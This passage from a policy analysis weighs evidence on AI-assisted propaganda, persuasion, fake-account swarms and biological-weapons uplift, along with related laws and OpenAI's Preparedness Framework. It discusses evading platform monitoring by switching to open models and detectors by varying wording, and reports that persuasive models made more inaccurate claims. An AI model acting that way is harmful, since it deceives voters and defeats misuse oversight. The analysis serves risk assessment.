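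Eady and colleagues then compared each person's opinions and voting preference before and after the campaign. They found no meaningful relationship between the number of Russian posts in a feed and changes in opinions on eight issues, perceived polarisation or voting. Their central estimate was that the posts reduced Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. A gain at the top of that range would have exceeded Trump's margin in the closest states, so the study makes a decisive effect unlikely but does not rule it out. The most heavily exposed 1 per cent were only about 15 people. The study covered only Twitter, so it does not measure the effects of the agency's Facebook pages or the hacking of politicians' emails.

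By election day, 75 to 80 per cent of the Russian posts reached users through retweets by ordinary accounts that the users followed. One per cent of the Russian accounts supplied 89 per cent of the Russian posts in people's feeds. Nearly all the agency's accounts therefore had almost no audience, and adding more accounts of the same kind probably would not have helped.

### The cost of writing posts

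Musser calculated how much a propagandist could save by having a language model write short posts for a person to check. The model has five inputs:

- *w*, the writer's hourly wage, between $1.41 and $9.53 in reports on Russian operations
- *L*, the number of posts a person writes in an hour, between 5 and 25
- *α*, how many times faster a person can generate and check a draft than write a post, between 2 and 10
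- *p*, the share of drafts that are usable, perhaps after a light edit
- *IC*, the cost of running the model for one draft, at most about 2.4 cents

A post written by hand costs *w*/*L*, which averages 44 cents. With AI, the propagandist pays for checking and running the model on every draft, including the ones that go in the bin. AI is cheaper when

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*) ÷ *p* < *w*/*L*

Running the model costs so little that using it saves money roughly when *α*, the speed of checking drafts relative to writing posts, is greater than 1/*p*, where *p* is the share of drafts that are usable. Someone who checks drafts four times as fast as they write posts roughly breaks even when one draft in four is usable. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations of the other inputs and found an average break-even share of about 25 per cent. If at least 75 per cent of drafts are usable, the cost of each post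 falls by more than 67 per cent, which would save more than $3 million on 10 million posts. The largest saving was about 70 per cent.

Most of the remaining cost is the checker's wages, which limit how much automation saves, as in any partly automated job. Musser thought in 2023 that few propagandists would skip the checking. Today's models write much better, and a propagandist who trusted one enough to skip it would pay about 1 cent per post instead of 44 cents.

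However, these figures cover only the writing. Musser pointed out that maintaining fake accounts and finding channels for the material may cost more. If the Internet Research Agency had spent half its $10 million budget on writers and AI had cut that half by 70 per cent, the whole operation would still have cost $6.5 million. A state can probably afford either sum, so the saving matters more to small groups.

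Governments also had plenty of posts. By the end of 2021, operators linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets, according to data Twitter had released on fake accounts. Some of the Saudi tweets were automated quotations from the Quran.

Musser also tested whether AI companies could remove the saving by detecting and banning propagandists. If no other model were available, a company that caught somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent of outputs would make writing by hand cheaper than using its model. But if an open model were 90 per cent as reliable, propagandists would switch to it, and monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

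### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) is a rare comparison of the same operation with and without AI. DC Weekly was a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until 20 September 2023, it copied articles almost word for word from a few other sites, mainly The Gateway Pundit and RT. After that, it used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media, with the slant its operators wanted. The operators sometimes published the model's notes to them along with the article, which helped the researchers date the change.

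Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and compared the two periods. They did this because the site's owners and aims were probably much the same just before and just after the switch, which makes AI the most likely cause of a sudden jump. Output had slowed in the two months before the switch, so they used the busier months before that as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the effect. They found that the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day with AI.

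The design can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed in September, such as a larger budget, and there was no similar site without AI for comparison. Saved writing time also doesn't fully explain the result, because the operators had previously copied articles, which takes a minute or two each. The stray notes show that the model also scored possible articles for importance, so some of the time saved may have come from choosing what to publish.

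The evidence on the range of topics is weaker than the headline result suggests. The researchers used a statistical model with 28 topics and measured each article's entropy, which is zero if an article covers one topic and rises as it covers more. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55 per cent, which the researchers call almost double. Because entropy measures how mixed each article is, the average would not rise if a site covered far more subjects in articles that each stuck to one. The site's wider choice of sources is better evidence that it broadened its coverage, as is a separate test in which the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69. That increase remained sizeable after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

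An experiment with 880 American adults tested the persuasiveness of ten articles about Ukraine from each period. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the main claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from. DC Weekly had more than doubled its output without a measurable loss of persuasiveness or credibility.

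Wack and colleagues did not measure whether DC Weekly gained readers. The site's known successes were about a dozen invented stories, including one that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated that story on social media, including members of the US Congress. The researchers describe these stories as carefully crafted and think that the thousands of other articles mostly served to make the site look like a real newspaper. AI increased the amount of this background material, which may still have been useful because it made the site easy to replace. The BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, and within months several similar sites had appeared under the names of other American cities.

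### Persuasion by conversation

An AI system can also argue individually with millions of people, which no propagandist could previously afford to do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested how well this works. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They then rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of a control group.

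The average conversation lasted nine minutes, and the average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at first. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. In the one experiment with a follow-up, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

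Tailoring had much less effect here than in phishing. Giving the AI information about the person added only 0.43 points on average. Training mattered much more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in the later stages of their training were 3.5 points apart. Of the eight persuasion strategies the researchers tried, telling the AI to use facts and evidence worked best. The AI became more persuasive as it made more factual claims, but also less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations, almost 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

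In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win bonuses. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and newer AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters.

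The models wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage therefore came from producing more text, which helped because somebody had agreed to read it.

The participants had agreed to take a paid survey, whereas a voter contacted by a campaign has to notice the message, answer it and then keep arguing about politics with a stranger for ten minutes. In the 2025 experiments, participants could collect their fee after two exchanges and went on for seven on average, so the conversations evidently held their interest once they had begun. But the study could not show how many people would begin one without being paid.

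Suppose a campaign writes to a million voters and 1 per cent of them (an invented rate) have such a conversation. If the conversation moves those 10,000 people by 9.4 points, the average shift across the million is 0.09 points, and about 0.04 a month later. Doubling the number who reply would double the average shift. Making the AI as persuasive as the best combination in the experiments would increase it by only about 70 per cent.

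The effects also fade. In September 2026 the researchers contacted 2,782 participants from the comparison with human persuaders, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A campaign that wanted a lasting effect might have to get the same person's attention repeatedly.

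*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with AI and $100 with traditional campaigning, including the cost of reaching the voter. AI therefore saves about a quarter to a half of the total, a much smaller proportion than it saves on writing a post, which costs a small fraction as much by machine as by hand. The paper concludes that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracies in 2025, but that the risk would grow as more people used them.

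### Swarms of AI-run accounts

AI agents may also be able to take over some of the distribution, as Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argued in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, work across platforms and need little supervision. One person could run thousands of these accounts.

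In their view, the Internet Research Agency's weak results show the limits of human operators, who are expensive and slow and can test few variations of a message. A swarm could try many messages and keep the ones that work. It could also join an online community and stay for months. Varied wording would help it avoid detectors that look for accounts behaving alike. Their most interesting argument is that a swarm could create a false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a thousand apparently independent voices might persuade someone when one voice would not.

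Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and other researchers are more sceptical, arguing that demand and distribution limit misinformation, so a larger supply should make little difference. The evidence from 2016 fits this view, since most of the Russian posts went to a few users who were already sympathetic. Discussing their own results in 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues argued that exposure to online content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure, so reaching more people can matter more than making each message more persuasive.

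A rough calculation with the 2016 figures shows how the agency's share of posts depends on how much others post. Four of the 145 daily posts from Russian accounts, news media and politicians came from the Russian accounts, or just under 3 per cent. If the agency alone had posted ten times as much, and feeds had shown posts in proportion to the number published, its share would have risen to 22 per cent. If the news media and politicians had also posted ten times as much, its share would have stayed just under 3 per cent. Real feeds do not show posts in proportion, because they depend on what people share and which posts the platform displays.

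The disagreement is therefore about whether AI can win an audience in addition to writing for one. The agency relied on ordinary users to retweet it, and a swarm that was good at befriending users might get more retweets per post. But Schroeder and colleagues themselves present the harms as conditional. They note that people may move to smaller groups or to news outlets they trust, and that platforms have a commercial reason to intervene before users leave.

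Two of the uses Schroeder and colleagues describe do not need a large audience. One is harassment. When a thousand hostile accounts target one journalist, only that journalist has to read the messages, and people tend to read messages about themselves, so volume does harm directly. The other is publishing text to get it into AI training data. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently for this purpose. Human attention does not limit how much text AI developers can collect, and hundreds of millions of people already consult chatbots every week. Schroeder and colleagues cite the network as evidence that propagandists are trying this, not that it works.

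Platforms could respond by making accounts scarce again. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argued in *Personhood credentials* that dependence on human labour had limited the scale and quality of online deception. They proposed a credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing who. Each issuer would give a person only one, so a platform could limit the number of verified accounts per person. A propagandist could still pay to use other people's credentials, but would then have to pay for every account.

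### How much engagement AI-assisted campaigns won

AI companies have published the most recent evidence on real campaigns. They rate them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for material that stays within a single community on one platform, to six. It measures how far material spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. These ratings come from the September 2026 misuse report by Anthropic and from two others, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026):

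| Campaign | Size | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan posts praising a minister | Batches of 50 tweets | 1 |
| Chinese-origin criticism of US technology policy and tariffs | Large batches of short comments | 1 |
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising firm | About 70 sites and at least 8,913 articles | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | 3 |
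| Russian promotion of a supposed think tank | About a dozen Telegram channels, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| Pro-Russian news in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts on one FM radio station | 4 |

How much these campaigns published was a poor guide to how many people they reached. The French firm published in about 20 languages but drew little visible engagement. The campaign with the highest rating had a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created and funded in 2017, and the station already had an audience before the campaign used AI. Anthropic found more generally that most of the material drew little or no real engagement and that the widest reach came through state media.

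In another operation, people linked to an Iranian opposition group had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts. The contacts apparently did not know that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operation reached few people, and one invented news headline went to just over 30, but those people had a reason to read it. This resembles the fraud conversations more than mass propaganda.

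The poor results may not discourage the companies that sell such services. The Malaysian platform let its users set how many artificial views an account should receive, and someone requested a million views in support of the prime minister. A client who sees only the view count may be satisfied even if no voter has noticed the campaign.

The reports probably understate what AI can do for a propagandist. Anthropic shut down several operations before they could build an audience, including the French one, so their low ratings partly reflect how early it caught them. Neither company can see campaigns that run entirely on open models. The Bangladeshi case also shows how much one person can now produce. The operator, rotating through 29 Claude accounts, supplied material for a continuous cycle of livestreams on three platforms. Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no evidence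 that they had spread further.

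## Biological weapons, where one success may be enough

Biological weapons are the strongest case against treating scale as more important than feasibility, because a single success could kill thousands of people. Each attempt to make one is slow and difficult, whereas a propagandist whose campaign fails loses little and can start another the next day.

### Why the first success matters most

In fraud, the thousandth success does about as much harm as the first, so the total harm depends on the number of successes. A contagious disease is spread by the people it infects, much as each copy of SQL Slammer sent itself to new machines. The attacker therefore has to succeed only once, and being able to repeat the attack easily adds little. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cites COVID-19 as an example of the damage that even a moderate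 pandemic can do.

On this view, what matters is whether AI lets somebody succeed who otherwise could not. It matters little whether AI makes an attack easier for people who could already carry one out. Society also gets no practice, because the first successful biological attack could do its damage before anyone had learned anything, whereas banks and email services have had millions of small frauds to learn from.

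Too few attacks have occurred to calculate a by-hand baseline from past cases, so researchers ask forecasters instead. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median estimate was a 0.3 per cent chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. If such an outbreak killed exactly 100,000, that would amount to 300 expected deaths a year, although in nearly every year nobody would die.

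The estimate covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks. It is very uncertain, since the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a 200-fold difference.

### Feasible for whom

Several governments have run biological weapons programmes, so developing these weapons has been feasible for states for decades, but it is not feasible for most individuals. An AI system that taught novices to do the work would raise scale as well as feasibility, because more people would be capable of it.

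Suppose that every capable person has the same chance *q* of carrying out an attack in a given year, and that there are *n* such people. The chance of at least one attack that year is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 0.1 per cent (an invented number, like the others in this example), the results are:

| Capable people | Chance of at least one attack in a year | Average number of attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
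| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 10 | about 1% | 0.01 |
| 100 | about 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | about 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |

Making the act feasible for the first person raises the yearly chance of at least one attack from zero to 0.1 per cent. Going from 10 capable people to 1,000 adds about 62 percentage points. So even if one success is enough to cause a disaster, the risk still depends largely on how many people could achieve it. Beyond a few thousand people, the chance of at least one attack can hardly rise further, but the average number of attacks keeps growing, and later attacks would presumably do further damage.

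The formula assumes that everyone who tries succeeds. If only one attempt in 20 worked, the yearly chance of a successful attack with 1,000 capable people would be about 5 per cent instead of 63. Adding 990 novices, who would probably fail more often than trained scientists, should therefore raise the risk by less than the table suggests. AI could also raise the risk without increasing *n*, by making people who were already capable more likely to succeed.

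It also assumes that everyone is equally likely to try. Unequal intent makes little difference on its own. If ten of the 1,000 people each had a 10 per cent chance of attacking and the rest had none, the chance of at least one attack would be 65 per cent. But if those ten could already attack without AI, giving the other 990 the skill would add no risk. AI could also add more risk than the assumption implies, because the novices who seek this kind of help may be much more likely than the average biologist to want to use it.

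Finally, the attempts have to be independent, and attempts by people who rely on the same AI model are not. The model may give them all the same bad advice, or the same safeguard may stop them all. Suppose that the safeguards prevent every attack in nine years out of ten, but fail in the tenth, when each of the 1,000 people has a 1 per cent chance of success. The average is still one attack a year, but the chance of at least one in any given year falls from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent, because the attacks all happen in the years when the safeguards fail, with an average of ten in each of those years.

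### Tests of planning and knowledge

How much *n* could grow depends on uplift, which researchers first measured on plans and test questions because these are safer and cheaper to study than laboratory work. Mouton and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, ran one such exercise. According to RAND's newsletter article *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), teams of experts played malicious groups planning a hypothetical attack. Some had only the internet, while others also had a language model. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk, but the exercise is now mainly of historical interest.

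Walsh (2024) warned against treating that finding, or a similar one from OpenAI, as conclusive. RAND had recruited only 15 groups of three people, so one unusually able member could affect the result as much as the AI did. The participants also used models with their safeguards in place, and some lost time to refusals.

Anthropic ran its own planning trials with safeguards removed. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan, and graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the results against a detailed list of steps, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute found in July 2025 that Anthropic was the only one of seven AI companies to have reported a trial of this kind. Anthropic gave the control group internet access because the internet is the easiest alternative to AI. In its early trials, novices did somewhat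 better with AI, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Uplift on computer-based tasks became clear with the models of mid-2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But only 57 people took part, and the models did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were mostly passing on the models' answers.

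AISI got a similar result for written plans. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for a demanding piece of virus work, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute checked feasibility in a laboratory.

### The laboratory trial

Writing a plan that an expert could carry out is very different from carrying it out. Before 2026, published studies of AI and hands-on biology were either very brief or involved no more than about ten people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran between June and August 2025.

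The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks chosen to represent the skills needed to produce a virus, using harmless materials. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions for meeting them. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

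Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks. The group with AI was 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no uplift in completing the tasks, but it can't rule out a large one, because at the top of that range AI would have raised the success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent.

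People with AI showed signs of a smaller benefit. They did better on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. They also got further through the intermediate steps. In an analysis added after seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical one, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

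Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Most of the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed also overestimated how many novices would succeed. Their median predictions were 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent.

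The forecasters barely changed their minds about the risk of an outbreak. After they learned the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Parry and colleagues also asked them for estimates supposing that a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. The median rose to 0.7 per cent, and to 1.3 per cent if 50 per cent succeeded with AI.

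The formula implies that when the risk is small, five times as many capable people should mean nearly five times the risk, but the forecasters expected it only to roughly double. A simple split fits their answers quite well: 0.2 percentage points of the risk do not depend on novices' skill, and the other 0.1 points grow in proportion to it. Accidents and attacks by trained scientists or states would make up the fixed part. The total risk would then be 0.7 per cent if novices' skill improved fivefold and 1.2 per cent if it improved tenfold. This calculation describes only what the forecasters believe, but it shows how a large uplift for novices can produce a smaller rise in total risk.

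### Hands, materials and waiting

Some of what a biologist knows is tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words, such as how to handle delicate equipment or what a healthy sample looks like. People usually acquire it by watching someone and then practising, which may be why both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An adviser who only reads and writes also depends on the novice to describe what went wrong, and a novice often does not know what to look for. In the group with AI, 40 per cent never showed a model a picture of their work.

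Advice cannot supply materials or a laboratory either. The trial provided both, so it left out problems a real attacker would have to solve, each with some risk of attracting attention. Organisms also take time to grow, so a novice who may get an answer from a model in seconds must still wait days to learn whether it was any good.

Good advice can save some of that time by preventing failures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each attempt takes four weeks. Raising the success rate from one in ten to one in five would cut the average time to success from 40 weeks to 20. In the trial, people with AI completed one of the tasks about six days sooner, and in fewer attempts, than people without it.

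Experts disagree about how much the need for hands-on skill protects against biological attacks. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people rely on this protection too much. They distinguish routine skills, which a novice can learn in weeks or months, from the judgement needed to deal with unfamiliar failures, which takes years. They note that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone, so basic laboratory competence is common.

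This makes the barrier to novices look lower, but it also weakens the case that AI would greatly increase the number of people with basic skills. If hundreds of thousands of people already have those skills and attacks are still extremely rare, something else must be limiting attacks, such as intent, materials or judgement. AI would add more to the risk if it supplied judgement than if it supplied only basic skills.

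A second look at the Active Site trial suggests that bad advice was also a large part of the problem. One task began with decisions that participants could make on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who got that far as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the lab work seemed to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is a rate of 41 per cent, about twice the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

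If better models had given all 60 a workable plan, and 41 per cent had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who spotted the models' mistakes may also have been better at the practical work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Even so, the finding matters for newer models, because errors in the work done on a computer are the ones they are most likely to fix. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes and handled badly worded questions much better.

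### The models of 2026

Nobody has published a repeat of the laboratory trial using 2026 models, so the best measurement of hands-on uplift is more than a year out of date. The forecasters expected little change. Their median prediction was that 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. But Parry and colleagues point out that AI has improved on test questions faster than most forecasters expected.

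Test questions have become less informative because models answer many of them correctly. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks no longer distinguish one model from another, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risks.

Company trials have moved from novices to trained scientists. In tests for the system card (safety report) of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates either the model and the internet or the internet alone. Among the 33 participants, those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average and the others 0.37, a substantial uplift in planning for people who already know a great deal. But according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the system card, the model tended to overcomplicate plans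 and was poor at telling workable approaches from unworkable ones. In the trial built around a catastrophic scenario, expert graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and credible in practice.

Anthropic's later assessments were less reassuring. In June, it said its judgement about Claude Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help somebody with basic training but could not replace rare experts. Anthropic based these judgements partly on tests that outsiders cannot repeat, although a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate this particular ability.

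Other tests suggest that expert judgement is still a weakness for AI. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects in drug discovery and genomics, up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 41 per cent (95 per cent interval 34 to 48) of the criteria, which were based on what the scientists decided. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge. Someone with a little training may be able to supply that hint, but a novice probably can't, which is another reason to expect AI to help trained people more.

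The clearest cases of worrying use so far also involved trained people. The physician Céline Gounder summarised five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic selected these cases itself, as it did the surveillance cases, but a trial of novices would not measure the help that trained users receive.

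Robots could eventually reduce the need for people to do laboratory work by hand. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the equipment. People still built, stocked and repaired the laboratory and interpreted some of the results, and the demonstrations covered only a narrow range of work. A user of such a laboratory would need less skill but would depend on its skilled staff, who could refuse a request or report it.

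### Measuring uplift in time

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a post by one of the people who ran it, published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Four new leading models came out during the trial. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year and starting work on trials with teams of experts, which will be harder to design because there is no established procedure to measure success against.

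The post also leaves open whether trials like this one overstate or understate the danger. Participants had a free laboratory and did not have to work in secret, but they had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help or study at home. A determined person could take years and switch to a better model whenever one came out.

Evidence that arrives slowly is tolerable when a company can still act on it. If a trial shows that a model is more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can tighten the safeguards if the model runs on the company's own computers. Nobody can do that for an open model that people have already downloaded, so every novice it can help stays in *n*.

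## Laws and company rules that count scale

Governments have sometimes restricted the automated version of an act while leaving the manual version legal. The US Congress did this with phone calls in 1991. AI companies faced a similar choice when deciding which of their models' abilities should trigger extra safeguards, and lawmakers have since drawn on those decisions.

### The automatic dialling law of 1991

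The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricted recorded messages and automatic diallers, which generate phone numbers and call them. A company needed a person's consent before using either to call a mobile phone, or before playing a recorded sales pitch to a home. Emergency lines and hospital rooms had similar protection. A salesperson could still dial the same numbers by hand and talk to whoever answered, although a national Do Not Call list has also restricted live sales calls since 2003.

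Congress found that more than 300,000 solicitors were calling more than 18 million Americans every day, or about 60 people each. A live sales call takes up the caller's time as well as the recipient's, which limits how many calls a company will make, but a recording takes up only the recipient's time. Congress also worried that sales calls could block emergency lines. A dialler working through numbers in order could occupy several of a hospital's lines at once, which is the kind of effect McKenna and Hartzog call "scale is different". The Act banned using diallers to tie up two or more lines of the same business at once.

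Few people would sue over one phone call, so the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act lets them claim $500 for each illegal call, and up to three times as much if the caller broke the law knowingly. The total therefore grows with the number of calls. In 2019 a jury found that the marketing company ViSalus had made 1,850,440 illegal calls, which came to $925 million. In 2022 an appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge to consider whether so large a total was unconstitutional.

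The Act gave companies with assets to lose a strong reason to comply, but it did much less to stop fraudsters. YouMail, a company that blocks unwanted calls, estimated that Americans received 58.5 billion automated calls in 2019, or nearly 180 each, though this includes welcome ones such as appointment reminders. By then internet calling had made calls almost free, and many callers were abroad and used false numbers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, had ordered $208.4 million in fines for such calls since 2015 and collected $6,790. These figures show that the Act didn't end the problem, but it may still have reduced it, since nobody knows how many calls there would have been without it.

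Part of the Act also went out of date. It defined a dialler by its ability to generate random or sequential numbers, as the machines of 1991 did. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that equipment without this ability fell outside the definition, so a system that automatically calls everyone on a stored list may be exempt. But the Act's rule on artificial voices does cover voices made with AI, as the regulator confirmed in 2024. In 2019, Congress also required phone companies to adopt technology that checks whether a caller's number is genuine, which helps even when nobody can find the caller.

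### What OpenAI counts as new

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which abilities of its models the company measures most closely. It tracks an ability if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for the ability to lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that follow the potential for that harm closely.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
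- **Net new:** people could not bring about the outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, and without the most advanced AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can stop it from following.

OpenAI counts an outcome as "net new" if people could not previously achieve it as described, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Something people could already do therefore counts if AI lets them do it far more often, lets new kinds of people do it, or makes it much cheaper. With this definition, OpenAI accepts the main point of the four-step argument.

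A fixed baseline such as 2021 also makes a large change visible when it happens through a series of small improvements. But another clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor.

The severity criterion excludes far more than "net new" does. Tailored phishing at a few cents per message would probably count as net new, but its victims would have to lose hundreds of billions of dollars for it to count as severe. OpenAI doesn't say that these losses must come from one event, or specify a period for counting them. If it allowed a yearly total, an AI system that increased cybercrime by half would qualify, because it would add $250 billion a year to Anterola and colleagues' baseline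 of $500 billion.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in the same update because it did not fit the criteria. It said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it would deal with misuse through its usage rules and investigations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risk areas. The evidence on propaganda gives OpenAI some support, since most AI-assisted campaigns have won little attention.

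### High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each ability it tracks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that a model with High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while one with Critical capability could create unprecedented ones. The High threshold is therefore mostly about scale, while the Critical threshold is mostly about whether a harm is feasible at all.

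OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do so by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the work of finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. The harm OpenAI describes is a larger volume of existing kinds of attack. A model that only wrote better phishing emails might not qualify, because writing was not the bottleneck for mass phishing.

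The High threshold for biology also concerns something that is already possible. A model crosses it by giving people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI expects this to make attacks more likely and more frequent. In the terms used earlier for biological weapons, the model raises *n*, the number of capable people.

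At the High level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At Critical, it must also have them during development, and the 2025 text requires the company to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to the Critical level, and expressed moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity.

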